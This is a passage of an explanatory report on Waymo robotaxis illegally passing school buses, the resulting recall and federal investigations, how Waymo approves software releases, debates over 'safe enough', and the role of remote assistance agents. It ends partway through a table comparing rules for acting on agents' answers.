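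Those five violations do not prove that the fix failed. Waymo did not finish updating its cars until November 17, so some or all of the five may have involved cars still running the old software. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* places them after November 17, which would be much more damaging, but the district counted from November 5 in its own letter. If Waymo did tell the district on the first day of the 12-day rollout that the problem was solved, that claim was premature.

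An incident on December 1 is clearer evidence because every affected car had the update by then. The district told Reuters that a Waymo car had been involved in another incident with a school bus that was loading children, according to a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while its buses were picking up and dropping off students. In a November 24 email, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service and disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. It was more cautious about freeway construction zones in 2026. NHTSA noted in its recall notice that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy.

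On December 2, Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct a recall after reviewing information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo filed recall 25E084 on December 10. It covered 3,067 vehicles, and its remedy was the software they had been running since November 17. The recall therefore put the fix on the public record without changing anything in the cars. The Austin district already considered the fix inadequate.

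Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. But Koopman roughly calculated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Settling this would require the number of illegal passes and the number of encounters with stopped school buses, for both the cars and human drivers. On December 3, 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus.

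### Who noticed the fault first

Waymo's field monitoring caught the first known case, which happened on September 22, but the company recognized it only later. The car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded. The date matches the Atlanta incident, but Waymo's recall report does not include the city, and NHTSA describes the Atlanta car as having stopped, so these may be two different events.

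The public learned of the problem from a televised video from Atlanta, and footage from Austin's school bus cameras then showed that it had happened more than once. It is unclear whether Waymo's engineers began the analysis that led them to the cause before or after the Atlanta video aired. NHTSA asked Waymo how it had first learned of each incident, so the agency may know.

Some of the incidents may predate the August release. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* dates the district's videos from the first week of classes in August, weeks before Waymo deployed the release broadly. Education Week reports that Atlanta's schools have counted nine violations since May 2025. Both dates may only mark when the counting began, but if any of these incidents happened before August 20, the August release did not cause them.

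Koopman sees a problem for Waymo whether or not the behavior was new. If the cars had been passing school buses all along, the company either did not know or did not act until the public complained. If the behavior was new, validation missed it, and the millions of miles driven with earlier software had not predicted how the cars would behave around school buses.

He also points out that most of the reports come from Austin because Austin has the cameras, whereas in Atlanta somebody has to see the car and report it. A city with no reported violations may have nobody recording them. The cameras also provide the ground truth that Koopman asked for. They are independent of Waymo's foundation model, so a car's misreading of a stop arm does not affect what they record.

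### The incidents after the remedy

Austin had documented 23 incidents by the time the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation on January 23, 2026. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends improvements but does not regulate. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one incident, on January 12. The car stopped and sent a remote assistance agent a question about whether the bus had active signals, and the agent wrongly answered no.

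The November update could not have prevented that error by correcting how the car weighs blocking a bus against waiting for it. The Atlanta incident may have had yet another cause, since Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway and the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign. The update may have fully fixed the fault Waymo diagnosed while its cars continued to pass school buses for other reasons. In that case, a test for the diagnosed fault would find no problem, but parents and police would see the same behavior as before.

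In early February, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that the company was evaluating each incident and developing further fixes, some of which were already in its software. He said Waymo was also working with the Austin district to collect data on different lighting patterns and conditions, The Verge reports. This suggests that the company's existing data, and perhaps its simulated buses, did not cover enough of the variety on real streets.

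On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) stresses that a recall query is not a finding that the fix failed. Such a query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall.

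The statement that "most" incidents came after the remedy gives a share of a total that NHTSA keeps confidential, so it doesn't show whether the rate per mile rose or fell. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks before the remedy was complete. The fleet drove about 2 million miles a week then, or 18 million in all. Roughly 35 school weeks passed between the remedy and the query, and at an average of 3 million miles a week, the fleet would have driven 105 million miles in that time. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, most would have come after the remedy, but the rate per mile would have fallen by about three quarters. If the agency's count stopped in January 2026, when Waymo's answers to its questions were due, the same 30 incidents would have occurred over far fewer miles, and the rate would have risen.

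Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports the same claim. This is encouraging, particularly for Austin, where every bus had a camera. But schools were closed for part of that time, and not every violation leads to a citation. NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the Austin district, which had documented 19 violations by November 2025. A better measure would be the number of camera-equipped buses that Waymo's cars have met since March. If they have met 1,500 with no violations on video, the rule of three puts their failure rate at those buses below about 1 in 500.

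## Who decides that new software may go on the road

Software can evaluate a new release, but people at Waymo decide whether it may carry the public. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes twelve criteria for judging a release, three levels of approval and several ways of limiting what an approved release may do. All nine authors work for Waymo, and one is its chief safety officer.

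Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, a shorter account for the public, says the review comes before every major change, such as a safety-relevant software update, a new service area or a new type of vehicle. Somebody must decide beforehand which updates are safety-relevant, and Waymo does not explain who does this or how. It isn't always obvious which updates qualify. The release behind the school bus incidents, for example, made an ordinary change to how the software predicted other road users' movements.

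### The twelve criteria

The table groups Waymo's criteria by kind of evidence, whereas Waymo groups them by engineering activity, such as road testing or simulation. Some criteria rely mainly on measurements of the driving, others on whether staff have completed a process, and two on how experts interpret the evidence.

| Kind | Criterion | What Waymo checks | Where judgment enters |
|---|---|---|---|
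| Measurement | Collision avoidance testing | How well the car handles conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a reference driver | Choosing the scenarios, the reference driver and the passing scores |
| Measurement | Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers | Deciding how far to trust the prediction |
| Measurement | Impeded progress | How often and how long the car stops improperly, drives too slowly or gets stranded | Deciding how much obstruction is tolerable |
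| Measurement | Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios, and violations per mile or per encounter | Turning laws into testable requirements and choosing which matter most |
| Process | System safety | Whether engineers have finished their hazard analyses and verified the resulting requirements | Estimating how likely and how severe each hazard is |
| Process | Cybersecurity | Whether staff have assessed known weaknesses and dealt with the serious ones | Estimating how hard an attack would be and what it could do |
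| Process | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its test | Writing the requirements and rating the risk of any that failed |
| Process | Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with every reported bug in scope | Imagining the worst plausible result of each bug |
| Process | Risk management | How many issues above "very low" risk remain open, and for how long | Rating the risks and approving each resolution |
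| Process | Field safety | Whether the company finds and acts on new risks from cars in service | Deciding when to restrict or suspend service |
| Expert judgment | Vulnerable road users | Notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Deciding whether the overall pattern meets the targets |
| Expert judgment | High-severity assessment | How the car performs in scenarios that could cause serious injury | Estimating how many such scenarios nobody has thought of |

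Even the most quantitative criteria depend on choices, such as how to group test scenarios. In collision avoidance testing, another road user causes a conflict, for instance by running a red light. Waymo compares its software's response with that of a reference driver, such as a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), and then scores the scenarios in groups. If the software does better than the model in 30 scenarios, equally well in 60 and worse in 10, the group may pass. But if those 10 all involve cyclists at night, they would fail as a separate group.

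An attentive driver is harder to use as a benchmark for crash rates. On its public page of crash statistics, Waymo says it lacks good figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it compares its cars with all local drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. A software release could crash less often than that average and still crash more often than an attentive driver.

Targets may also have to change as a fleet grows. At a rate of one stranded car every 50,000 miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would have 80 stranded cars a week, and one that drives 20 million would have 400. A city's fire department would notice the increase even though the rate per mile had not changed. Waymo takes the planned scale into account when it sets these targets.

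The process criteria give people a reason to act before anyone gets hurt. A car that starts moving beside a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, but the worst plausible result is a child's death, so staff should treat the bug as urgent even if no crash has been recorded. But completing a process doesn't necessarily make the car safer. Waymo considers a bug resolved once it has received an "appropriate disposition", which presumably can mean either fixing the bug or accepting the risk.

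In the high-severity assessment, experts estimate what they have not yet found. One clue is how quickly new dangerous scenarios turn up. If a team found 40 in one quarter, 10 in the next and 2 in the third, few might remain, unless all of its search methods missed the same kinds of scenario. Waymo gives priority to scenarios above a certain frequency, but Favarò and colleagues give that threshold only as "X%".

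### Three levels of approval

Each evaluation method has an owner, an expert who runs it and proposes its targets. When a release comes up for review, the owners write and present reports on how it performed. The Safety Framework Steering Committee, a group of senior technical and management leaders, turns the proposed targets into formal guidance. It later considers the owners' reports together and drafts a recommendation on the release. The Safety Board approves the targets, with or without changes, and makes the final decision on the release.

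Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each round of evaluation. Suppose the limit is 0.5 improper stops per thousand miles and a release makes 0.6. If the reviewers chose the limit after seeing that result, they could easily persuade themselves that 0.6 was fine. With the limit already set, anyone who wants to approve the release has to acknowledge that it missed the limit and argue for approving it anyway.

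A target set early can still be a poor one. The owners propose targets for their own methods and later report whether the release met them, while the Board approves both the targets and the release. Favarò and colleagues write that the targets draw on the expertise of the people who do the assessment. If those people share a mistaken assumption, it could pass through all three levels. Waymo's main internal protection against this is a separate team that writes the safety case and questions the reasoning behind the process.

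### Why there is no single score

No criterion formally outranks another, and missing one target does not automatically stop a release. However, Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked whole deployments and restricted others already under way, though they give no examples.

Some criteria carry more weight than others in practice. A new criterion usually starts as background information and gains a formal role only after Waymo's experts are confident in it. Reviewers also see measurements outside the twelve criteria, including a "hillclimbing report" that compares each release with earlier ones to check that the software is improving as expected.

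Waymo does the final weighing qualitatively because it has no way to add the risks together. One criterion produces crashes per million miles, another the share of hazard analyses that engineers have finished, and a third an estimate of how hard it would be to hack the car. A near miss with a cyclist may also appear under several criteria, so a total would count it more than once. Somebody would also have to decide how bad a delayed ambulance is compared with a broken leg.

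Waymo describes quantitative evaluation as the "empirical core" of its deployment decisions and human judgment as an addition. That description fits the evidence reviewed, but Waymo does not use a formula to turn that evidence into a decision.

A rule that every release must meet every target would be easier to audit, but it could keep worse software on the road, because rejecting a release leaves the previous one in service. Suppose the current software illegally passes one stopped school bus in 200, while its replacement passes one in 2,000 but makes slightly more unnecessary stops than its target allows. A strict rule would reject the safer release. However, a Board that is free to approve releases that miss a target could, under pressure, excuse a serious failure, and outsiders would have no way to distinguish that from a justified exception.

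### Approval with limits attached

The Board also decides how the company may use a release. It can leave difficult conditions, such as dense fog, out of the ODD until there is more evidence. It can start with part of the fleet and expand in phases, while extra monitoring compares the driving with the predictions. It can also cap the total miles and divide them among cities according to how well Waymo understands each one, since heavy rain, for example, may be within the ODD everywhere but fall much more often in one city than another.

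The expected number of crashes is the predicted rate multiplied by the permitted miles. Suppose Waymo predicts 0.7 injury crashes per million miles for a new release, close to its fleet's actual rate of 0.67 through June 2026. The table shows what would happen at three invented stages, both if the prediction were right and if the true rate were three times as high.

| Stage | Permitted miles | Expected injury crashes if the prediction is right | Expected injury crashes at three times the rate | Chance of no injury crash at three times the rate |
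|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cars | 100,000 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 81% |
| Wider rollout | 1 million | 0.7 | 2.1 | 12% |
| Whole fleet for a week | 4 million | 2.8 | 8.4 | Under 0.1% |

A low cap limits the harm from a bad prediction, but it also makes the mistake harder to detect. In the first stage, a release three times as dangerous as expected would probably cause no injury crashes, so monitoring has to rely on more frequent events. A fault that caused hard braking once every 5,000 miles, for example, would appear about 20 times. Rarer faults can go undetected, as the school bus fault did.

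The best way to divide the miles among cities depends on whose safety counts. Waymo's cars had 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.81 in Atlanta, so a Board that wanted the fewest crashes involving its own cars would send them to Phoenix. But the benchmark rates for human drivers are 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.44 in Atlanta. If every robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving, a million miles would prevent about 1.4 injury crashes in Phoenix and 5.6 in Atlanta. Waymo's Atlanta rate is based on only about seven crashes, but the human benchmarks differ so much that better data would probably still show a larger benefit in Atlanta.

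Keeping a good release off the road can also lead to more injuries. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days.

### What crash statistics can and cannot decide

In 2016, two researchers at RAND, an American research organization, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves by driving alone. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the human record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They used the formula

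n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

where R is the chance of driving one mile without a death, C is the desired level of confidence and n is the number of miles without a death. For 95 percent confidence that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers, n is about 275 million miles. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 is about 2.75.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety through test driving alone and would need other methods. Even without a fatal crash, a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed 12.5 years to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Measuring a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20 percent would have taken the same fleet some 400 years, over about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. Google had 55 self-driving cars at the time and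 had tested them over about 1.3 million miles.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 and would have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million in early July. But their figure assumes that nobody dies and that the system stays the same throughout, whereas Waymo's total covers many releases. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant finding about deaths. At 4 million miles a week, a single release would need 69 weeks to reach 275 million, but Waymo replaced the faulty school bus software in less than three months.

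Even evidence from milder crashes comes too slowly to decide whether to approve a release. Suppose a new release doubles the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. If Waymo accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 5 percent chance of missing the change, it needs about 24 million miles of driving to detect the increase. The whole fleet would take six weeks to drive that far and would have about 32 injury crashes instead of 16. Waymo's cars have had only about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths in 271 million miles. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take roughly 1.4 billion miles, or almost seven years at the current pace.

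Waymo's strong overall record also provides little evidence about kinds of road it does not cover. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, and Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways. Waymo says it uses its safety framework and safety case to claim, before deployment, that a release is safe enough, and it does not present these statistics as proof of that claim.

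Simulation can provide some evidence about deaths before they happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are encouraging, but all of the crashes began with human mistakes, so they cannot reveal a mistake that only software would make.

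### The dispute over "safe enough"

Many companies and regulators start from what engineers call a positive risk balance, which means that the automated car is at least as safe as a human driver. This definition doesn't specify which human drivers to compare it with. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions comparing it with unimpaired drivers only, and even a goal of no crashes that are the car's fault.

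People also disagree about how large the improvement should be. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, cite a report that popularized a 10 percent improvement as enough to justify deployment. They also cite a survey study in which people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers but would broadly accept only a hundredfold improvement. Waymo's human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so the limit would be about 3.4 under the first standard, 0.75 to 0.94 under the second, and 0.04 under the third. Waymo's rate of 0.67 meets the first two but is far above the third.

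Koopman, the safety engineer, and Widen, a law professor, argue that no average safety figure is enough by itself. They imagine cars that halve road deaths, but the people still killed are all children getting on or off school buses. In another example, the cars cut pedestrian deaths by 90 percent, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. They point out that courts don't let people offset a crime with a good record, so someone who has saved a thousand lives can still be convicted of homicide.

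Their second objection is about who bears the risk. If total deaths fell while more pedestrians died, risk would have shifted from people inside the cars to people outside them. Waymo's record shows no sign of this so far. Its rate of injury crashes is below the human benchmark by 93 percent for pedestrians, 86 percent for cyclists and 82 percent for motorcyclists, compared with 82 percent overall. Koopman and Widen also worry about cars that brake unexpectedly and get hit from behind, after which the company blames the other driver. Waymo's rate of front-to-rear injury crashes is 48 percent below the benchmark. These crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth in the benchmark, because the rates of other kinds of crash are lower still. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) also describes this effect.

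A third objection is that self-driving cars might look safe only because they are new and have automatic emergency braking, while the human benchmark includes many older cars without it. The computer driver could then be worse than a person driving the same new car. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re, which Waymo cites, largely answers this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent models, close to its 92 percent reduction compared with all human drivers.

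These figures answer the objections about groups of people and types of vehicle much better than the objection about specific hazards, because those hazards may not show up in crash data, as with the school buses. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) uses as its main example robotaxis that stop because they are unsure what to do and block emergency crews. San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 cases of interference by the robotaxis then operating in the city. None definitely caused an injury, but each risked delaying help. Koopman and Widen therefore propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints. One would be a low average risk, and others would cover specific behaviors and the people at risk from them.

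California banned Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) sets the company's crash record beside the state's description of its cars as an "imminent hazard". The two are compatible, particularly since the published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. Besides the cars that entered construction zones, one tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo said that it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, but it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over closed freeway lanes and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

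Waymo replies that the debate offers a "false choice". Favarò and colleagues again call for measuring both averages and single events, and the twelve criteria include both. The two sides largely agree on this point.

Koopman and Widen's constraints would all have to hold at once, so good results in one area could not make up for bad ones in another. Waymo's process gives no criterion formal priority, so a release could in principle be approved with an excellent crash rate and a poor record around school buses. For clear and serious violations, Koopman and Widen have the better argument, because a car's unusual skill at junctions is little comfort to a parent when the car ignores a school bus's stop arm. But their approach still requires someone to decide what failure rate is acceptable, such as one in 10,000 encounters or one in a million.

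### Limits that outsiders cannot see

Waymo does not publish the targets a software release has to meet. Favarò and colleagues write that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after they have settled which measurements to use. That order makes some sense, because an early benchmark based on a poor measurement could become the standard for the whole industry. But Waymo already uses its own targets, and it could publish them without proposing them for anyone else.

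Unless Waymo publishes its release targets, nobody outside the company can tell whether the August 2025 release met them all or was approved despite missing one. If it met them all, the targets or the tests were inadequate, and if it missed one, the Board misjudged the risk. Koopman (2024) recommends that companies state their release criteria in advance and track the results to earn public trust. The Center for Auto Safety's *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) lists questions for regulators and the public to ask, on the grounds that most people affected by these cars cannot fully check the industry's claims. If Waymo considers its targets too sensitive to publish, it could give them to a regulator before each review and report afterwards which ones the release had missed.

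Other developers have published different parts of the process. According to Favarò and colleagues, Aurora's framework sets out the structure and topics of its safety case, while Gatik, which runs self-driving delivery trucks, has committed to having its safety determination validated. They say that earlier publications did not settle how a company should turn "absence of unreasonable risk" into a decision. Waymo's account answers more of that question because it identifies the kinds of evidence and the people who approve a release. Aurora's framework is more useful for seeing what a company has to argue, and Gatik's commitment concerns whether anyone checks the conclusion.

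Everyone at Waymo's three levels of approval works for a company that earns more when its cars drive more. The Safety Board sets the mileage caps while Waymo is trying to quintuple its fleet. Koopman (2023) told a congressional committee in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety. Companies also have a strong incentive to avoid a disaster. Cruise, then a rival robotaxi company, suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. But that incentive is strongest for crashes that make the news, and much weaker when a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone in a city where the buses have no cameras.

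## Remote staff who answer the car's questions

People approve a release before cars use it to carry passengers. Remote assistance agents deal with what comes up afterwards, one car and usually one question at a time. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares Aurora's agents to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who monitor a flight from start to finish, because its own agents see a car only after it requests help.

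### From question to answer

A Waymo car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, such as traffic cones in an unusual arrangement. According to Waymo's reply to Senator Markey, the car may do so even when it could confidently proceed. The system then matches the request with an available agent certified for that type of question.

According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives around it. The agent can also rewind the video. The 3D picture shows only what the software has detected, so a pedestrian the software missed would appear only in the video.

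An agent can answer some questions with just a yes or no, or by naming the lane that cones have closed. An agent can also tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, draw a suggested path. In one of Waymo's examples, a car met a truck on a blocked, narrow street, and the agent guided the car into a private driveway, which Waymo's cars normally avoid, to let the truck through.

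The car continues to make its own decisions while it waits for an answer, and Waymo says the vast majority of requests are resolved before an agent responds. When an answer arrives, the software checks it against the current scene and may use it, delay acting on it or reject it. One car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into that path. If nobody answers, an Aurora truck is supposed to make a safe maneuver by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. If a Waymo car remains stuck, roadside staff come and drive it away.

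Remote staff take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer, which is too slow to prevent a collision. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit and slightly injured a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road between stopped vehicles. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) mentions a remote agent only after the impact. The agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb.

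### Advice, remote driving and a person on board

In remote driving, a person elsewhere does some or all of the steering and braking. The experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describe an operator who assesses the scene, sends a series of driving commands, guides the vehicle back to a safe state and watches it until disconnecting.

Delay matters much more when staff drive the car remotely than when they advise it. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), the report of the Senate inquiry, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph travels 13 feet in that time. The inquiry found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance, where the car is often standing still.

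The table shows what the seven companies told the inquiry in February and March 2026.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas and Pennsylvania | No figure |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Michigan | 100–140 (worst case 500) |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
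| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car and, as a last resort, drive it | Texas and California | No figure |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 within the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | United States | Worst case 333 |

Only Tesla said its staff may drive a car remotely. They can take over when the car is stationary or nearly stationary, and then drive at no more than 10 mph. At that speed, the car travels about four feet during a 300-millisecond delay. Tesla argues that this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

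Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. When a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, an agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Unlike either kind of remote worker, a safety monitor inside the car supervises the driving for the whole trip. According to the inquiry, Motional typically had a monitor on board. Waymo plans to use them for its freeway tests in California. Tesla has not made clear whether its robotaxi mileage includes trips with a monitor on board.

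### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of East Oltorf Street in Austin. The morning was clear, and children were boarding the bus, which had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The NTSB used video to reconstruct what happened next.

The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three others then passed the bus in the lane next to the car. The car sent a request that read "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle drove by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind followed, and nobody was hurt.

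In *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, Shepardson (2026) writes that the passing vehicles prompted the car to ask remote staff. The NTSB gives only the order of events, not whether one caused another. If Shepardson is right, the car correctly decided to stop, then checked that decision with remote staff because human drivers were breaking the law.

The NTSB's preliminary report, released in March, does not explain why the agent said no, what was on the agent's screen or how long the agent looked at it. The wording of the question may have contributed, since "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Investigators had not yet determined the probable cause of this incident or of similar ones in Austin, including one on January 14 involving a bus on a special-needs route.

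Senator Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driver's license, whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture, and why the car followed unsafe advice. The lack of a US license is an unlikely explanation because the agent worked in Michigan, and the Waymo staff who hold foreign licenses are in the Philippines. A slow connection is also unlikely, since the median delay to Waymo's American centers is 0.15 seconds and the bus had been stopped long enough for four vehicles to pass it.

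The third question is harder to answer because all seven companies assured the inquiry that their software would not act on dangerous advice. Software can reject a path when it detects a cyclist on it. But this car had asked about the signals, presumably because its software could not identify them reliably, so it may have had little to check the answer against. The car could also pass the bus without hitting anything, so a collision check could have worked as designed and still let it break the law.

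### The agents and what the companies disclose about them

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. A senior group called the Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions and contact with the police. In February 2026, Waymo reported having about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars. At that ratio, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 agents, although the company expects its cars to need help less often as the software improves.

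In normal conditions, 70 agents seem to be plenty. At California's rate of one remote assistance stop every 200 miles, the whole fleet would make about 120 stops an hour, or fewer than two for each agent. The agents also get requests from cars that don't stop, so they are busier than this, but Waymo does not say by how much.

Markey's office objects strongly to agents without US licenses. Only Waymo uses such agents, apart from a few Motional employees with disabilities. Waymo replies that it trains its overseas staff in local road rules, tests every agent on each type of request and retrains all agents every six months. A test about American school buses would be more useful for this job than a general driving exam, but Waymo has not published how well its agents do on such tests.

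Working conditions and training vary a lot between companies. Aurora's agents work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's agents work shifts of under eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days, and Tesla takes an agent off duty for coaching if an audit finds a gap in the agent's knowledge.

The companies also respond differently to agents' mistakes. Waymo immediately withdraws an agent's certification until the agent has retrained. Aurora investigates the cause of the error and may change its software or procedures. Aurora's method is more likely to prevent a repeat if the cause was a confusing question or a poor picture, because retraining one agent would not fix the problem for other agents.

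None of the seven replies gives an error rate for agents, though Waymo measures their "correctness and handling time". All seven also omit the frequency of requests and the share of answers that change what a car does. Waymo listed its ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential, but the same letter gives the number of each.

The inquiry also asked for every crash, disengagement or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional reported no such crash or near miss. In a letter dated February 17, five weeks after the incident in Austin, Waymo declined to answer. The NTSB described the agent's mistake two weeks after that letter. The mistake is the kind of error that the inquiry was meant to find, although Waymo might argue that an illegal pass without a crash falls outside the question.

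Few rules govern this work. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) found that only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States. After the inquiry, it announced planned legislation on remote operators' location, qualifications and connection delays. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a November bill that would let Washington, DC, limit remote operators' hours and set the number of cars per operator.

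### Attention, fatigue and habit

People who supervise a machine that almost never fails tend to become complacent. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* also describes the related "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which a passive supervisor may struggle to understand what went wrong and choose the right response.

Waymo largely avoids the first problem because its agents don't have to watch cars that are driving normally. But they aren't involved at all until a request arrives, and then they have seconds to understand the scene. In Austin, three vehicles had already passed the bus by the time the car sent its request. Rewinding the video would help, but it takes time, and Waymo scores its agents partly on how quickly they finish.

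Research on remote operators covers both kinds of work. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) is about continuous monitoring. Participants used screens, a vibrating wearable device or both to notice hazards at eight possible positions around a ground vehicle, or 14 around an aircraft. They then reported what they had perceived and rated their own awareness and workload.

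In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to an agent's actual job. Each of their 23 participants tried three ways of guiding automated cars past roadworks, with up to four cars requesting help at once. An experiment of this size is suited to comparing interfaces, but much less suited to measuring rare mistakes. By the rule of three, it would take about 600 answers without a mistake, or about 26 from each participant, to show that agents err less than once in 200 answers.

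Fatigue is another concern, particularly on night shifts. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* studies people who search seabed images for threats, sometimes after long hours at sea collecting the images. Software marks possible targets, but the operators still have to stay alert through a long visual search, and lack of sleep makes that harder.

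Companies would like to detect tired agents before they make mistakes. Tesla says its software can detect inattention, but does not say how reliably. Researchers have studied the problem for longer in air traffic control. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a systematic review, found that most of the experiments took place in simulators. Only four studies used data from real shifts or similarly realistic settings, and none had produced a model for predicting lapses that was validated on live operations.

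Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, is a particular risk when the car proposes a plan and the agent only has to approve it, as at Motional and May Mobility. Suppose one plan in 200 is bad. An agent who approved everything without looking would be right 99.5 percent of the time, and a random audit of 200 approvals would find only one mistake on average. To find out whether agents are checking, a company has to include plans it knows are bad among the real ones. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

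### When an answer should let a waiting car go

The Austin car had already done the right thing when it asked its question. If it had waited until the stop arms folded, the agent's mistake would have had no effect. So one possible rule is that an agent may make a car more cautious but never less. Another is that a car needs two matching answers before it stops being cautious.

The table compares these rules using invented numbers. Cars stop for a school bus and ask about its signals 1,000 times. The signals are on in 800 cases and off in 200, for instance because the bus is parked. Each agent answers wrongly one time in 100.

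| Rule | Illegal passes caused by wrong answers | Cars left waiting for no reason |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's "No" is enough | 8 | 2 |
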